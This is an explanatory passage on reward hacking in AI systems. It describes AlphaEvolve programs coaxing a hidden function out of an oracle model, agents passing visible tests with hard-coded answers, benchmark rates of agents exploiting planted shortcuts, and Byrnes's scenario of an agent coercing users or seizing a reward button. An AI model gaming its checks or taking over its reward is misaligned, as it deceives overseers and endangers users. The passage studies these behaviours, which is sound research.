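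Another loophole involved a language model inside the evaluator. AlphaEvolve had to write programs that identify a hidden mathematical function. The programs could pay to question an "oracle", a cheap language model that knew the function and was told not to reveal it. They evolved to phrase their questions so that the oracle sometimes repeated the function in its reply, and the best programs were the ones that got it to do this fastest. The researchers then restricted the oracle to yes or no answers, which stopped the leak, but the answers were often wrong.

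A score can also leave out part of the task even when the program does nothing that looks like cheating. On the problem of covering a square grid with as few rectangles as possible, the researchers asked for a method that works for every grid size but scored it only on sizes that are perfect squares. AlphaEvolve found programs that are optimal for all of those sizes but unreliable for others.

*Evolving Ranking Functions for Canonical Blow-Ups in Positive Characteristic* (2026) reports similar trouble in a search for a quantity that measures progress in a geometric procedure. In the first few runs, AlphaEvolve used a count of objects created so far, which tracks how long the procedure has been running rather than how the geometry has changed. Some apparently perfect scores came from test cases that were too weak. The mathematicians could fix these faults because they understood the problem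 well enough to recognise a suspicious solution.

### Passing tests without doing the task

A test suite usually covers a small sample of what a program should do. Suppose a task asks for a function that recognises prime numbers, and the visible tests check 7, 10 and 13. A program that returns true only for 7 and 13 passes, and so does a genuine attempt that mistakenly counts 1 as prime. Both would fail a larger set of hidden tests, so *Countdown-Code* (2026) doesn't treat such a failure as proof of cheating. It uses a separate monitor to look for copied test values and hard-coded answers, and reports confirmed cheats as a share of the solutions that pass the visible tests.

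Programs that cheat their tests are a bigger problem when the task is hard. Suppose a policy solves a hard problem honestly in 0.1% of attempts and cheats its way past the tests in 1%. With 1,000 attempts, it will almost certainly produce a program that passes, but only about one passing program in 11 will be honest. More attempts raise the chance that some program passes, but they don't raise the expected share of passing programs that are honest, so a developer who picks a passing program at random gets an honest one at most about 9% of the time. If the policy solved the problem honestly in 50% of attempts instead, about 98% of the passing programs would be honest. When programs are selected by a numerical score like AlphaEvolve's, the chance of getting an honest one can be even lower, because a cheat may score higher than every honest solution.

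Reported rates of reward hacking vary widely. *EvilGenie* (2025) found it in all three commercial coding agents it examined, and found it far more often when the problem was ambiguous. Among Anthropic's reasoning models, the rate fell as the models became more capable.

*BAITBENCH* (2026) gave seven agents machine-learning tasks with shortcuts planted in them, such as test examples that nearly duplicate the training data. Across all tasks, AI judges classed 57.1% of the final solutions as reward hacking, with rates ranging from 20.8% for Kimi K2.5 to 76.1% for Claude Opus 4.6. Prompts that stressed valid results didn't reliably reduce the cheating. These rates suggest that many agents will take a shortcut when there is one, but they don't measure how often agents cheat in ordinary work, because the tasks were built to offer shortcuts.

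Exact rules offer little protection against cheating if the software that runs the game has a flaw. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) let five models play a series of text games with a built-in way to cheat. Two never cheated in this setting. The other three often played several games, winning some and losing others, before they found the exploit, and then used it in almost every later game. AlphaZero could not have cheated this way because its only actions were legal moves.

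### Rewards from the world

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, want to extend this kind of learning beyond tasks with an exact checker. They accept that programs like AlphaZero didn't progress from closed problems with one precise reward to open-ended real-life problems. They say preference training is limited because people judge an action before anyone knows its consequences. An agent trained this way can't discover a strategy that its raters don't appreciate.

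Silver and Sutton propose grounded rewards, which measure what actually happens. For a cake recipe, the reward would come from someone who tasted the cake rather than from an expert's prejudgement of the recipe. A fitness assistant could learn from heart rate, sleep and steps taken, and a language tutor from exam results. Since a single signal wouldn't capture what a user wants, a neural network would choose and combine signals for each goal. Users would report how satisfied they were, and the network would adjust its choice of signals to correct any misalignment.

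Rewards based on real-world outcomes would help with answers that are persuasive but wrong, because a persuasive recipe still scores badly if the cake is bad. But the network that combines the outcome signals into a reward is itself a learned evaluator, and its output is what the system is trained to maximize. The data would also come slowly. AlphaProof could generate 100 million proofs because checking one takes only computing time, whereas a fitness plan takes weeks to show a result.

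The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes objects that the proposal leaves the alignment problem unsolved. If the reward depends on the user's heart rate and steps, a sufficiently capable agent could get a lot of reward by forcing the user to exercise under threat. In Byrnes's view, the agent wouldn't be failing to generalise from training, because the reward function really would give this behaviour a high reward. User feedback helps only while the user controls it. He makes the same point about a reward that people give by pressing a button, which reflects what they want only until the AI can get hold of the button.

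One objection to Byrnes is that reward hacking would also limit capabilities. An agent that fakes papers and writes code that only appears to work isn't much use, so companies would have to solve the problem before they could build anything very powerful, and the same tools would help with alignment. Byrnes agrees that developers will probably fix the cheating seen in current models, because they can see and penalise it. But he thinks they can get useful work out of an agent without solving the deeper problem. People could withhold the reward until they were sure a plan had worked, and the agent might still turn against them once it had the chance. The person who raised the objection answered that waiting for human verdicts would be slow and expensive, and would make it hard to push an agent's abilities beyond those of human experts.

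Both expect ordinary debugging to deal with failures that people notice, but they disagree about whether an agent could become very powerful while its reward still had errors that nobody had noticed or that it was too late to correct. The coding results don't settle this, because the researchers in those tests knew where the shortcuts were.

### From checkable to uncheckable tasks

Perhaps developers won't need a checker for everything. A model that learns to reason carefully about mathematics might also give better advice and judge other models' answers more accurately. We have some reason to expect more accurate judging where the judge could solve the problem itself. Zhou's judge accepted far fewer wrong answers when it first committed to its own solution. DeepSeek likewise instructs a judge comparing two open-ended answers to write its own answer before looking for mistakes.

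DeepSeek's benchmark results look encouraging at first. DeepSeek-V3 is built on the same base model as DeepSeek-R1 but didn't go through R1's large-scale training on reasoning. The table compares the two on tasks without an exact checker and on two kinds of task that have one:

| Benchmark | What it tests | DeepSeek-V3 | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0 | Open-ended answers, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 70.0 | 87.6 |
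| Arena-Hard | Open-ended answers, judged by GPT-4 Turbo | 85.5 | 92.3 |
| IFEval | Following explicit instructions | 86.1 | 83.3 |
| C-SimpleQA | Factual questions in Chinese | 68.0 | 63.7 |

In January 2025, R1 also tied for first place on Chatbot Arena, where people vote between anonymous answers, in a ranking that adjusts for length and formatting. This makes it less likely that R1's gains on open-ended tasks merely reflect GPT-4 Turbo's biases as a judge.

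But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of checkable tasks, because R1 was also trained on examples of writing and other work without a checker. DeepSeek considers these examples crucial for such tasks. To measure the transfer, a developer would have to train two copies of a model that differ only in their practice on checkable problems, and have people judge their open-ended answers. The benchmarks also measure how good R1's answers are, not how well R1 would judge the answers of a policy trained to exploit R1's mistakes.
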